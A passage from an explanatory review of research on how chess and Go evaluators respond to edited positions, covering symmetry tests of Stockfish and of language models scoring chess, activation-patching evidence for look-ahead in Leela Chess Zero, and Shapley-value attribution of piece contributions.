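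Both studies count a violation only if the scores differ by more than two limits, one absolute and one relative to their size. The relative difference between scores a and b is

|a − b| / (|a| + |b|).

Scores of 1,000 and 1,100 centipawns differ by 100, as do scores of 50 and 150, but the relative difference is 0.05 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. If a pair counts as a violation only when it exceeds both 25 centipawns and a relative difference of 0.25, only the second pair qualifies.

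Martin and colleagues got nearly the same results under the original conditions. For the colour swap, 30.9% of positions were violations with the strictest limits and 10.5% with the loosest. They then changed one or two conditions at a time. The table gives the change in the violation rate, apparently in percentage points, averaged over all the limits they tried.

| Change from the original conditions | Colour swap | Left-right reflection |
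|---|---|---|
| Depth 15 or 20 | +6.9 | −1.9 |
| Only positions from real games | about 0 | not given |
| Real games and depth 20 | −7.7 | −6.9 |
| Stockfish 16 instead of 15 | −3.7 | −0.9 |

Searching deeper did not improve consistency on the original mixture of positions, and it worsened consistency for colour swaps. Martin and colleagues had expected the opposite. Using only positions from real games left the average violation rate unchanged but made large violations much rarer. With the loosest limits, the rate fell from about 10% to about 1%. Consistency clearly improved only when they combined real positions with deeper search. On 21,000 further positions from the chess website Lichess, searched to depth 20, the average rate for reflection was 3.4%, and almost no position violated the relation when the absolute limit was above 30 centipawns.

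Violations can also come and go as the search deepens, so a test's result can depend on the depth at which the search stops. In a position from a game played by the former world champion Magnus Carlsen, Stockfish gave White an advantage of 0.66 pawns at depth 20. After a colour swap, it gave Black an advantage of 2.17 pawns at the same depth. With the medium limits, the two scores had agreed at every depth from 12 to 19, and they agreed again at every depth from 25 to 30.

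Martin and colleagues conclude that every position has a depth beyond which the violations stop. They tested 200 real positions for up to 15 minutes each and found no exceptions. A sample of that size can't rule out exceptions in about 1.5% of positions, and a violation could also reappear after the 15 minutes.

### The order of the moves

Martin and colleagues traced many of the violations to the order in which Stockfish searches moves. At the start of a search, the engine has no information about which moves are good, so it begins with an arbitrary order. Reflecting the board or swapping the colours changes that order.

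Stockfish uses *alpha-beta* search, which stops examining a move once it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one already examined. In its textbook form, this saves time without changing the score, whatever the order of the moves. But Stockfish also takes shortcuts that can change the score, such as searching less deeply after moves that come late in its move list. In two equivalent positions, the same good move may therefore come late in one list and not be searched deeply enough, but come early in the other and get a full search.

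To test this explanation, Martin and colleagues changed Stockfish's code so that it listed the moves of the two positions in matching order. Among positions whose score had differed after a colour swap, this eliminated the difference at depth 10 for 95.4% of the random positions and 64.5% of the Lichess positions. This is strong evidence for the explanation because the change acted directly on the suspected cause.

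The evidence is weaker at depth 20, where matching the order removed only 10.0% of the differences in random positions and 4.9% in Lichess positions. Martin and colleagues report that about half count as explained if remaining differences below 0.4 (apparently in pawns) are accepted. But the median difference in the Lichess positions was only 0.06 to begin with, so many pairs may already have met this looser standard.

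The largest differences at depth 20 arose when Stockfish found a forced mate in one position but missed it in the equivalent one. This happened in more than 3% of random positions and 0.4% of Lichess positions. Matching the order brought the scores close together in about 45% of these cases for random positions and 60% for Lichess positions, and the rest are still unexplained.

Martin and colleagues call the behaviour "a feature, not a bug". Forcing a consistent order would slow Stockfish down without making it play better, so its developers have no reason to do it. This is a good argument against treating the violations as programming errors. But someone who analyses Carlsen's game at depth 20 still gets an advantage of 0.66 or 2.17 pawns depending on an arbitrary ordering, and at least one of those scores is misleading.

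The move-order experiment removed many differences without changing the evaluation function, so a violation by the whole engine is poor evidence of a fault in the network. A fairer test of the network would compare its raw outputs for the two positions, without search. Fluri and colleagues report results without search only for Leela's best-move test.

Stockfish 16, from June 2023, is the newest engine in any of these tests. The Chessprogramming wiki notes that Stockfish dropped its hand-written evaluation, so the results for that version are mainly of historical interest. Leela's developers have adopted transformer networks, according to Mathiot and colleagues. Nobody appears to have published the same checks for those networks or for later versions of Stockfish, although researchers have since applied the relations to language models that evaluate chess. Left-right reflection would be a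 good first test for the newer engines because it works on ordinary positions with pawns once neither side can castle, provided that the program does not already convert both boards to the same input.

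## The same symmetry tests applied to language models that evaluate chess

A chess engine stores an exact record of which piece stands on which square. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, receives the position as text and must work out the board from it. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, points out that a system cannot reason about a position it represents wrongly. If a language model gives a position and its mirror image different scores, it may have misjudged the position or misread the text.

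In *Beyond Accuracy: A Geometric Stability Analysis of Large Language Models in Chess Evaluation*, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran symmetry tests on six language models: GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek Chat, Kimi K2 Turbo and Grok 4.1 Fast. They used seven sets of 500 items, with Stockfish 16.1 as the reference. All six models date from 2025 and newer ones have superseded them, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do. The study first appeared in December 2025, and the revised version affects how to interpret its main claim.

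### What the models had to score

Chess software usually writes positions in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), which lists the board row by row from the top. Letters stand for pieces, with capitals for White, and digits count consecutive empty squares. The table shows how three edits change the notation for one of Hu and colleagues' examples, in which White has a king and a rook against a lone king.

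| Edit | Pieces in FEN | Score from White's point of view |
|---|---|---|
| None | `8/8/8/3k4/8/8/3K4/3R4` | White is winning |
| Half turn | `4R3/4K3/8/8/4k3/8/8/8` | Same |
| Left-right reflection | `8/8/8/4k3/8/8/4K3/4R3` | Same |
| Colour swap | `3r4/3k4/8/8/3K4/8/8/8` | Same size, opposite sign |

A half turn of the board reverses the entire string, while a reflection reverses each row separately. Neither changes the game, but a language model has to recognise this from quite different text.

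Rotation, reflection and colour swap each had its own set. A fourth set gave the models the same position in FEN and as an English description. The descriptions leave out some information on purpose, so a model may have a good reason to score them differently. They can also reveal part of the answer, as in a sample from the first version that ends by saying the evaluation "slightly favors White". In that version, the format change produced the smallest average difference of any test for all six models, from 36 centipawns for Kimi to 476 for Grok. Such remarks would help explain this result if many descriptions contained them, but it would be surprising if the descriptions only left out information.

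Another set pairs positions that have nearly identical notation but different values. Hu and colleagues generated a random position, played one random legal move, and kept the pair if the two strings were almost the same but Stockfish's scores differed by more than a threshold. The first version of the paper gives 100 centipawns as an example threshold. In a made-up example, White has a king on d2 and a rook on h4, and Black has a king on d5. If White moves the rook to e4, only the rook's row changes, from `7R` to `4R3`. But Black can now take the rook, so a won game becomes a draw.

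This set is a directional test, so it catches a model that responds too little, whereas the symmetry sets catch one that responds too much. If f is the model's score and s is Stockfish's, a suitable measure of the error is

|[f(x′) − f(x)] − [s(x′) − s(x)]|.

If Stockfish's score falls by 500 centipawns and the model's falls by 100, the error is 400. But in the first version, Hu and colleagues treated a small difference between the model's own two scores as a success. They praised GPT-5.1 for an average difference of 298 centipawns, although they had selected the pairs because their values differed. Without Stockfish's average difference on the same pairs, readers can't tell whether 298 is too small, too large or about right.

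The sixth set contains illegal positions, such as ones where one side has two kings, both kings are in check or a pawn is on the first row. The model should identify each position as illegal and give no score. The seventh set tests accuracy rather than consistency, using positions from real Lichess games in which only one move wins or saves the game.

### Are the pairs really equivalent?

Exact colour swaps and exact rotations of pawnless boards do not change a position's value under the rules, but Hu and colleagues also required Stockfish's scores for the original and changed positions to agree within set tolerances. This check mainly helps catch mistakes in how the pairs were made. For instance, the first version's description of the colour swap changes the colours, the turn and the castling rights, but does not mention flipping the board top to bottom. Without the flip, White's pawns would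 stand where Black's had been and move in the opposite direction, so the positions would not be equivalent and Stockfish's scores would usually differ by more than the tolerance.

Stockfish itself often scores equivalent positions differently, and the check discards those pairs. As a side effect, this probably leaves calmer positions, which may also be easier for the language models.

Some of the accepted pairs are only approximately equivalent because castling rights were lost. A left-right reflection moves a king from e1 to d1, where the ordinary rules do not allow it to castle, so the reflected position lacks an option that the original had. If Stockfish gives both positions similar scores, the lost option probably matters little, but this is the engine's estimate, not a consequence of the rules. A cleaner test would use only positions in which neither side has castling rights.

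Even with an exact pair, the experimenter has to work out correctly how the score should change. In an example from the first version, White can capture Black's queen with a pawn, and Stockfish gives White an advantage of 871 centipawns. Hu and colleagues had asked for scores from White's point of view, so swapping the colours should reverse the sign. Gemini scored the original position at +8,500 and the colour-swapped version at −30,000. Hu and colleagues report this as a difference of 38,500 and call it a collapse from victory to defeat, but Gemini's scores favoured the correct side both times. They were inconsistent only in the size of the advantage, by 21,500 centipawns, and both amount to a certain win.

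### Why nearly all the rotated pairs failed

No model scored the two positions within 300 centipawns of each other in more than 53 of the 500 rotated pairs (10.6%). The models often wrongly declared the rotated position illegal, and a pair with a missing score cannot pass.

A limit of 300 centipawns, the value of three pawns, can still be too strict for positions without pawns, because these are often very one-sided. A model that scores the same winning position at +1,500 and +2,000 fails, even though both scores favour the same side. In the methods section of their paper's first version, Hu and colleagues proposed counting a rotation failure only if the scores differed by more than 100 centipawns and had opposite signs. Reporting the number of these failures as well would show how often rotating a position changed which side the models scored as ahead.

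The rotation set also differs from the other symmetry sets because its boards look unlike anything in ordinary games. Hu and colleagues played 60 to 150 random moves from the starting position to get rid of the pawns. A model might call the resulting boards illegal or score them erratically whichever way they face. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), which asked models for the best move, found that GPT models up to GPT-5 did worst on unfamiliar, randomly arranged positions.

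Two controls would help to separate these causes. Submitting the unrotated position twice would measure how much the scores vary when the input stays the same. Reflecting the same pawnless boards from left to right would help show whether the half turn matters. If the reflected boards failed as often as the rotated ones, the strange positions would be a better explanation than the half turn. Asking the model to list the pieces on each square before scoring would also show how many failures began with a misread board.

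### How missing answers distort an average

When a model refuses to score one position of a pair, there is no difference to calculate, so Hu and colleagues averaged the differences only over pairs in which the model scored both positions. One of their averages uses 32 of 500 pairs and another uses 366.

Averaging the differences only over pairs in which a model scores both positions can make a worse model look better. Suppose two models each receive ten rotated pairs. Model A scores both positions in only two pairs, with differences of 50 and 150 centipawns. Model B scores both positions in all ten, with a difference of 100 centipawns in eight pairs and 900 in the other two. Model A's average difference is 100 centipawns and Model B's is 260, even though Model A failed to score both positions in eight of the ten pairs.

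| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with two scores | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Average difference in those pairs | 100 | 260 |
| Pairs with two scores within 300 centipawns | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Model A has the smaller average but gives consistent scores for a quarter as many pairs. A model that scores both positions in only 32 of 500 pairs cannot pass more than 6.4% of the test, however small its average difference. The pairs it scored may also have been the easier ones, so the averages of two models may not describe the same positions. The share of all 500 pairs that pass is a much safer figure, and it shows how badly every model did on rotation, which the averages do not.

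Refusals count as successes in the set of illegal positions. Gemini rejected 96.0% of them, GPT-5.1 90.0%, Kimi 82.2%, Claude 79.4%, Grok 55.6% and DeepSeek 44.2%. Hu and colleagues take a high rate as a sign of safety. But a model that called every position illegal would score 100%, and these models also rejected many legal rotated boards. A fair comparison needs to include how often each model wrongly rejects legal positions that look equally strange.

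Recording the refusals correctly is also difficult. In the first version, an automated check marked one of DeepSeek's answers as an invented score for an illegal position. The answer was 10,000, a code for a position that is illegal or already over, and DeepSeek was right to reject the position because it had a white pawn on the first row. The same version lists 279 illegal positions that DeepSeek failed to reject, but only 97 that it scored numerically. The other 182 are unexplained and could include unclear or missing answers, which are a different fault from confidently scoring an impossible board.

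### The accuracy-stability paradox

In the first version, Hu and colleagues claimed to have found an "Accuracy-Stability Paradox". GPT-5.1 ranked second for agreement with Stockfish but only fifth for consistency. They concluded that GPT-5.1 had memorised familiar positions and could not handle transformed ones, and that Claude and Kimi had a "genuine understanding of chess mechanics".

The table gives that version's averages in centipawns, where lower is better. The last column averages only the colour swap, the reflection and the format change. It leaves out rotation and also the near-identical notation, where a small difference is not a success.

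| Model | Error against Stockfish | Difference within pairs, all five sets | Rotation alone | Colour swap, reflection and format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 330 | 280 | 627 | 152 |
| GPT-5.1 | 362 | 655 | 2,531 | 149 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 394 | 311 | 726 | 166 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 443 | 402 | 997 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 595 | 640 | 855 | 595 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 736 | 719 | 1,047 | 593 |

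The paradox disappears when rotation is excluded. GPT-5.1 is then among the most consistent models, almost level with Claude, and the four most accurate models are also the four most consistent. Grok may rank last partly because Hu and colleagues switched off its reasoning mode to save time and money.

Memorisation is also a poor explanation for GPT-5.1's result. Hu and colleagues generated the positions for all five sets at random so that the models would not know them. GPT-5.1 was therefore no more likely to have memorised the original boards than the rotated ones. Reflections and colour swaps also change the notation, and GPT-5.1 had the second-smallest average difference on both. Hu and colleagues suggest that the more consistent models trained on rotated boards, but offer no evidence about the training data.

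The revised results weaken the contrast further. Claude and Kimi also failed the rotation test, though their smaller averages make this less obvious. No model had more than 10.6% of rotated pairs within the 300-centipawn limit. The results support a simpler conclusion than the paradox: all six models handled the rotated boards badly, and on the other symmetry tests, the models that agreed better with Stockfish also tended to be more self-consistent.

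### Tests on models from 2026

Nobody appears to have published a paired test of this kind on chess with models from 2026. The closest published test is a small check in *TsuGO*, a set of Go problems about whether a group lives or dies. Each model chose one of four moves in ten problems, then faced the same problems after a half turn, a reflection and a colour swap. *TsuGO* reports how often the new answers, translated back to the original board, matched the model's first choice. Its main experiments include 2026 models such as Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but this check's results are averages over unnamed models.

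| Version of the problem | Correct | Same move as in the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.7% | – |
| Half turn | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| Reflection | 31.1% | 64.4% |
| Colour swap | 28.9% | 77.8% |

Guessing among four moves would be right about 25% of the time, so the models hardly did better than chance on the original problems. Their choices were still far from random, because two independent random guesses would match only a quarter of the time. The models also did better after the half turn, which should make no difference to a competent player, but with only ten problems per model, this may be luck. The prompt asked for a single letter as the answer, so the test doesn't show whether the models would be more consistent if they could reason through the moves first.

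## Changing one detail so that the best move changes: tracing look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero uses search to explore the moves that could follow each option, but its network also plays well without search. The network might work out later moves internally, or it might only recognise patterns in the current position. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the network represents moves that it would play later, and whether its choice of move depends on them.

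Jenner and colleagues tested whether Leela looks ahead by using matched pairs of positions in which one small edit changes the best move. They copied activations from the network's run on one position into its run on the other and measured the effect on its choice of move. Wang and colleagues had only compared KataGo's activations between the positions of a pair. Jenner and colleagues conclude that Leela looks ahead in some tactical positions. Their experiments show that information about later moves influences its choice, but not how the network arrives at that information.

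### The network and the puzzles

The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate set of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares. The policy output scores a move using only the final activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on (the *target square*). Jenner and colleagues therefore guessed that the network would also store information about a later move on that move's squares.

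The positions come from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a record of the best continuation. Each player's turn counts as one move, so the solver makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. In the paper's main example, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4 with checkmate. The target squares of the first and third moves are therefore g6 and h4.

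Jenner and colleagues wanted puzzles that are hard to solve by simple pattern recognition, so they compared the network with a much smaller one from the same project. They kept a puzzle only if the small network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10% and the large network gave each at least 50%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the reply was fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) met these conditions.

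This selection suits a search for one clear case of look-ahead, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. But it doesn't show how often look-ahead matters in ordinary play. The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the solver's first move, usually to capture the piece there, compared with 47% of the original puzzles.

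### Making the corrupted twin

Jenner and colleagues call the edited position *corrupted*. A program makes it by adding a pawn of either colour, removing a pawn, or moving a piece other than a pawn to an empty square. The program discards illegal positions, such as one in which the player who just moved is in check. A typical puzzle yields a few hundred legal candidates, which then go through several filters.

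| Condition on the edit | Reason |
|---|---|
| The large network gives the original best move less than 10% | If the move still looked good, copying activations would have little effect |
| The small network's log odds for that move fall by no more than 0.2 | This removes edits that spoil the move for an obvious reason, such as an enemy pawn that attacks its target square |
| The value for the solver does not rise by more than 0.1 | This removes edits that merely offer something better, such as a free queen |
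| Of the remaining edits, the chosen one changes the small network's move probabilities least | This selects the subtlest edit |

The edit has to be small. If the board were very different, most of the activations would change, and the experimenter could not connect a copied activation with any particular feature.

The best move in the original position comes from Lichess's computer analysis, but the judgment that this move is no longer best in the corrupted version comes from Leela's own output, which may be wrong. This matters little here because the aim is to trace how the network reaches its choice, whether or not that choice is correct. It would be a serious flaw in a test of accuracy.

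The small network is a less reliable part of the design. If it hardly reacts to an edit, Jenner and colleagues take this as a sign that simple pattern recognition would not detect why the edit matters. But the large network has 109 million parameters and the small one 390,000, so the large network may just recognise many more patterns.

### Activation patching, step by step

For each pair, Jenner and colleagues proceed as follows:

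1. They run the network on the original position and record the probability of the correct move.
2. They run it on the corrupted position and save the activations.
3. They run it on the original again, but at one layer they replace one square's activations with those saved from the corrupted run. The later layers continue from the altered activations.
4. They compare the new probability of the correct move with the first one.

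They repeat this for each square and each layer. If the probability falls sharply, the activations on that square and layer carried information the network needed and that differed in the corrupted position.

They measure the fall in *log odds*. If p is the probability of the correct move, its log odds are

L = ln[p / (1 − p)].

A probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, so L = 0. At layer 10, patching the target square of the third move lowers L by 1.88 on average. Starting from 50%, the new odds are e^(−1.88) = 0.153, and the new probability is

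0.153 / (1 + 0.153) = 0.13, or 13%.

The same fall in log odds lowers the probability less when the network starts out more confident. The table applies three falls from the results to different starting probabilities.

| Starting probability | After a fall of 0.55 | After a fall of 1.5 | After a fall of 1.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% | 18% | 13% |
| 90% | 84% | 67% | 58% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 94% |

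The change from 50% to 13% illustrates the average effect. Leela's starting probability for the correct move was above 50% in most puzzles, because the selection rule requires at least 50% in every puzzle. From a 90% start, an average fall would still leave the correct move as the favourite.

### Which squares mattered

The most important square changes from layer to layer. In the early layers it is the edited square, because the two inputs differ only there. In the last layers it is the target square of the first move, because the move's score in the policy output depends partly on that square. Neither result is evidence for or against look-ahead.

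In the middle layers, the target square of the third move becomes important. In the example, the edit is on h6, and the largest effect shifts from h6 to h4 and then to g6. No piece moves to h4 until White's second turn, yet replacing the activations there makes the network much less likely to play the knight move now.

For comparison, Jenner and colleagues set a demanding baseline by taking the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle and averaging these maximums across puzzles. At layer 10 the average was 0.55, less than a third of the 1.88 for the third move's target square.

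The baseline controls for the choice of square but not for the edit. The correct move had to look bad in every corrupted position, so the experiment has no control edits that leave the best move unchanged. Copying activations from positions edited that way would show how much the procedure itself disturbs the network at the third move's target square. If that disturbance were large, the figure of 1.88 would overstate the importance of the information lost.

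The target square of the opponent's reply shows no similar effect, even in puzzles where it differs from the target square of the first move. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why, but they suggest that the reply may be too obvious to need much processing, or that hiding the opponent's best reply does not make the solver's first move look worse.

### Attention heads and a probe

A transformer moves information between squares through *attention heads*. Each head assigns a weight to each of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 ordered pairs of squares, and that weight determines how much information moves from one square to the other. The network has 360 heads, and patching their outputs one at a time showed that L12H12, a head in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect.

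In 29.8% of puzzles, L12H12's largest weight carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Setting that single weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. This generally had a much larger effect than zeroing all the other 4,095 weights at once. But in puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, zeroing the other 4,095 had the larger effect. This route through L12H12 therefore seems to matter mainly for sacrifices.

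Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks by which squares they connect. If the third move was a rook move to h4, for example, they blocked the information leaving h4 through the rook heads, except along the link to the square the rook would come from. The network could still process the rook's arrival but lost much of its access to the consequences. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles whose solution continues beyond the third move. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or the information leaving a random square, had little effect.

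Finally, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's activations as input. Given the target square of the first move, it predicted the third move with 92% accuracy on puzzles it had not trained on. Accuracy was 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe's success depended at least partly on what the network had learned. As with the classifiers for chess concepts in AlphaZero, this is only a correlation. The random copy is also easy to beat. A probe on the small trained network, which fails these puzzles, would better test whether the information is related to solving them.

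### The missing move history

Leela's network normally receives the seven previous positions as well as the current one, but a corrupted position has no previous positions because it didn't come from a real game. Jenner and colleagues tried leaving the history empty, filling it with copies of the current position, and inventing one. The choice usually made little difference, but in some positions it changed the network's output a lot, for reasons they could not identify.

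They therefore trained the network further until it behaved the same with or without a history, and ran all their experiments on this version, giving it no history. It plays as well as the original. They are less certain to have preserved how it chooses its moves, since their evidence is an informal observation that some attention heads still seemed to have the same function.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, returned to the original network and downloaded the real game behind each puzzle. They gave the corrupted position the same history as the original, so the two inputs differ only in the current board. However, no legal move leads from the last position in the history to the corrupted one, so the input is slightly unlike anything in training.

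To check whether this mattered, they repeated the patching in two other ways. First they filled the history of both positions with copies of the current board, which is how Leela handles a position without a history. Then they used the retrained network, which ignores history. Both gave the same qualitative results, so an inconsistent history can't be the main cause of the pattern. History could still have a moderate effect on the size of the falls, because they report no figures for the comparison.

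### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, the solver's third and fourth turns. He used the original puzzles and about 2,200 new ones with seven moves, with the same rules for corrupting them. (Cruz gives the original selection limits as 5% for the solver's first move and 70% for the reply, not 10% and 50%. Sandmann and colleagues give the same figures as Cruz, so anyone repeating the work should check the code.)

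Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves share a target square. In pattern 112, the opponent captures on the first move's target square and the third move goes elsewhere. In pattern 123, all three moves have different target squares. L12H12 had its largest effect on the 112 puzzles, where patching it lowered the log odds by 0.73. In the 123 puzzles, no single head had a strong effect.

The effect of patching the fifth move's target square also depended on the pattern. It was strong in 11223, where the opponent's second reply is again a capture on the square the solver has just moved to, weaker in 11234, and barely visible in 11233. For the seventh move, patching had a small effect, and the probe did only slightly better than on a network with random weights. Cruz concludes that the network can process information "up to seven moves ahead", which is a generous reading of the weak evidence for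 the seventh move. The evidence for the fifth move is stronger, at least in some patterns.

Cruz also asked whether the network considers more than one line of play, which Jenner and colleagues had not tested. The test required puzzles with two plausible lines, A and B. The network had to give the first move of each line a probability of at least 30%, and the reply and third move at least 70% each. The first and third moves of the two lines also had to land on four different squares. Only 609 of about four million Lichess puzzles met all the conditions.

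Here, each edit used to corrupt a position had to pass the original filters for both lines, A and B, so that both first moves stayed legal but became much less attractive. Any difference between the lines therefore has to come from the choice of square to patch.

Patching the third move's target square in line B often made the network more likely to play the first move of line A, and vice versa. The activations on that square therefore seem to support one particular line, so that patching them causes more than general disruption. The rise for A and the fall for B are not separate evidence, because the probabilities of all moves add up to 1. The effects were small, and the four puzzle groups Cruz plots contain only 36 to 111 puzzles each.

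### Puzzles that the network solves and then loses

The network may find a winning line internally and still not play it. To look for such cases, Sandmann and colleagues read a policy from every layer by switching off the contributions of all later layers and passing what remained to the policy output. A puzzle is *forgotten* if the correct move ranks first after some earlier layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, along with 23,601 that the network solved.

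In one of these positions, Black can sacrifice a rook by capturing on g4. The network gave the capture a probability of 88% after layer 10 and 61% after layer 13, the second-to-last layer, but only 12% in the final output. Another rook move, which leads to a roughly level position, got 40% in the final output. When the network evaluated the position after the capture, it gave Black a 97.9% chance of winning.

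An early layer can also rank the right move highly just because it is a capture. The capture on g4 already ranked first after layer 4, at 72%, and early layers often rank captures highly whether or not they work. About 78% of the correct moves in the forgotten puzzles are captures, so some of these puzzles may never have involved look-ahead.

Sandmann and colleagues address this by repeating the patching on 5,597 forgotten puzzles. They count a puzzle as showing look-ahead if patching the third move's target square lowers the log odds by a larger amount than 95% of patches on random squares do. About 5% of puzzles would qualify if that square were no different from a random one, but 85.9% did.

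They also tested whether the correct move depended on the route through L12H12. They used 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move was still ranked first after layer 13. The table shows how often the correct move was no longer ranked first after they removed weights from L12H12.

| Weights removed | Correct move no longer the favourite |
|---|---|
| The one from the third move's target square to the first's | 29.9% |
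| The other 4,095 together | 9.8% |
| The largest of the other weights | 5.8% |

The last row is a good control because it removes the same number of weights, and the head was using the removed weight heavily. The difference of 24 percentage points is strong evidence that the route matters in some forgotten puzzles. In the other 70%, the network still found the correct move without this route, perhaps because the information takes other routes. Also removing the matching weight in a head of layer 13 raised the share of puzzles where the network lost the correct move to 44.4%.

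Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the last layers lose these solutions because they shift the network toward safe play. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. To test this explanation, they used ordinary game positions to estimate a direction in the activations that makes the network give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats. Shifting the activations after layer 13 in the opposite direction recovered the solutions to 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

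On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same change solved 519 more and lost 129 that it had solved before. It also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had got right. Those puzzles had no earlier solution to recover, so part of the gain probably comes from making the network more willing to attack, which helps in puzzles full of sacrifices. The experiment supports the idea that a preference for safety makes the network rate the right move lower, but the 71.7% figure doesn't measure how many solutions that preference had overridden.

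The network's value output also raises doubts about the claim that it had solved these puzzles internally. At the start of a forgotten puzzle, it gives the solver a 21.6% chance of winning on average, compared with 63.0% for solved puzzles. The average for forgotten puzzles rises to 75.6% only after the winning move is played. The network may have enough information about the winning line to favour the move in a middle layer, but not enough for its value output to rate the position as won.

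The last layer is still useful overall. In a tournament between the policies from different layers, the full network was rated 2268 and the policy after layer 13 was rated 1670. With enough search, Leela also finds the solutions to forgotten puzzles.

### Look-ahead or only important squares?

A sceptic could explain the patching results without look-ahead. In the example with the knight on g6, h4 matters before anyone moves because a rook there could attack along the edge of the board. The network may have learned that a certain arrangement of rook, knight and king goes with a knight sacrifice, and may store part of that pattern on h4. Patching h4 would then damage the pattern and make the knight move less likely, even if the network never worked out what happens after the sacrifice.

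Jenner and colleagues reply that patching is only one of three lines of evidence, and that the attention heads and the probe support the same conclusion. The experiment with the piece heads is the hardest for the sceptic to explain. No rook stands on h4 in the starting position, yet the network's choice depends on information that moves from h4 along a rook's lines, and hardly at all on information that moves from it along other pieces' lines. A pattern that includes what a rook would do after reaching h4 is already a partial calculation of a later move.

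Evidence about the opponent's moves is much weaker. To look ahead properly, the network has to account for how the opponent's reply changes the board. Cruz's probe could identify the squares of the opponent's moves, but patching those squares had no significant direct effect in any group of puzzles where they differed from the squares of the solver's moves. The network may link two of its own moves that often go well together and largely ignore the reply between them. The result could also arise because the replies were too obvious, as Jenner and colleagues suggest, and their selection rule did favour obvious replies. Puzzles with two good replies, each requiring a different third move, would help to decide between these explanations.

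None of the three papers describes the algorithm the network uses. Jenner and colleagues list this as a limitation, and Cruz concedes that he cannot tell "true planning" from "sophisticated pattern matching". His finding that L12H12 responds to the same pattern of squares at different points in a line is compatible with both.

Unfamiliar positions might help show whether Leela calculates or relies on remembered patterns, since calculation should work better on them. Cruz built several positions with two ways to force checkmate on the third move, a situation he could not find among Lichess's four million puzzles. Leela sometimes chose neither, even in fairly simple cases. This is slight evidence for pattern matching, but he gives no success rate, and the forgotten puzzles show that a wrong move does not prove that the network missed the winning line. In one of the positions where Leela failed,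 L12H12 still gave most of its weight to the squares of the two checkmates, though that weight was small.

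## Removing pieces and adding random stones to measure what matters

Most of the edits described so far have an expected response. Rotating a chess position that has no pawns should leave the score unchanged, as should adding a stone certified as meaningless. Other researchers edit positions to measure how much each part contributes to the score. Nobody knows in advance how far the score should fall when a knight is removed, so these edits cannot prove an evaluator wrong, and their results are hard to interpret.

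### Removing one piece

The simplest method is to take a piece off the board, evaluate the position again and subtract. If x∖i is position x without piece i, the piece's contribution is

f(x) − f(x∖i).

Removing one piece at a time gives misleading results when the value of one piece depends on another. Suppose White has two rooks against a lone king. Either rook is enough to force checkmate, so removing one hardly changes White's chances, and both rooks get a value close to zero. If White has a bishop and a knight instead, they can force checkmate together but not alone. Removing either one turns the win into a draw, so each piece gets credit for the whole win. The table uses invented scores for White's winning chance, where 0.5 is a level position.

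| | Two rooks | Bishop and knight |
|---|---|---|
| Both pieces present | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Only one present | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Neither present | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fall after removing one | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| The two single falls added up | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| Fall after removing both | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The single falls add up to far too little for the rooks and to twice the correct total for the bishop and knight.

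### Averaging over the other pieces

The *Shapley value*, from the theory of cooperative games, divides a total among contributors who depend on each other. Imagine putting the pieces on the board one at a time in random order, and noting how much the score changes when piece i arrives. The Shapley value of i is the average change over all possible orders. If N is the set of n removable pieces,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ],

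where the sum runs over every set S of pieces from N that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of pieces in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the pieces in S arrive before i.

With two pieces, i arrives first in half the orders and second in the other half. Each rook in the example therefore gets

½ (0.95 − 0.50) + ½ (0.98 − 0.95) = 0.24,

and the bishop and the knight each get

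½ (0.50 − 0.50) + ½ (0.96 − 0.50) = 0.23.

The values now add up to the correct totals, 0.48 and 0.46. But a rook that its partner could replace gets almost the same value as a bishop that is useless without its partner. To distinguish the two cases, one can calculate the *interaction* between the pieces:

f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither).

This is −0.42 for the rooks, which duplicate each other's work, and +0.46 for the bishop and knight, which need each other.

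In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) extended this calculation to larger sets of stones. They chose ten stones in a position, five of each colour, and ran KataGo's value network with different combinations of them removed. Between 80% and 85% of the interactions were negligible, so fairly few combinations accounted for most of the score.

### Shapley values for chess pieces

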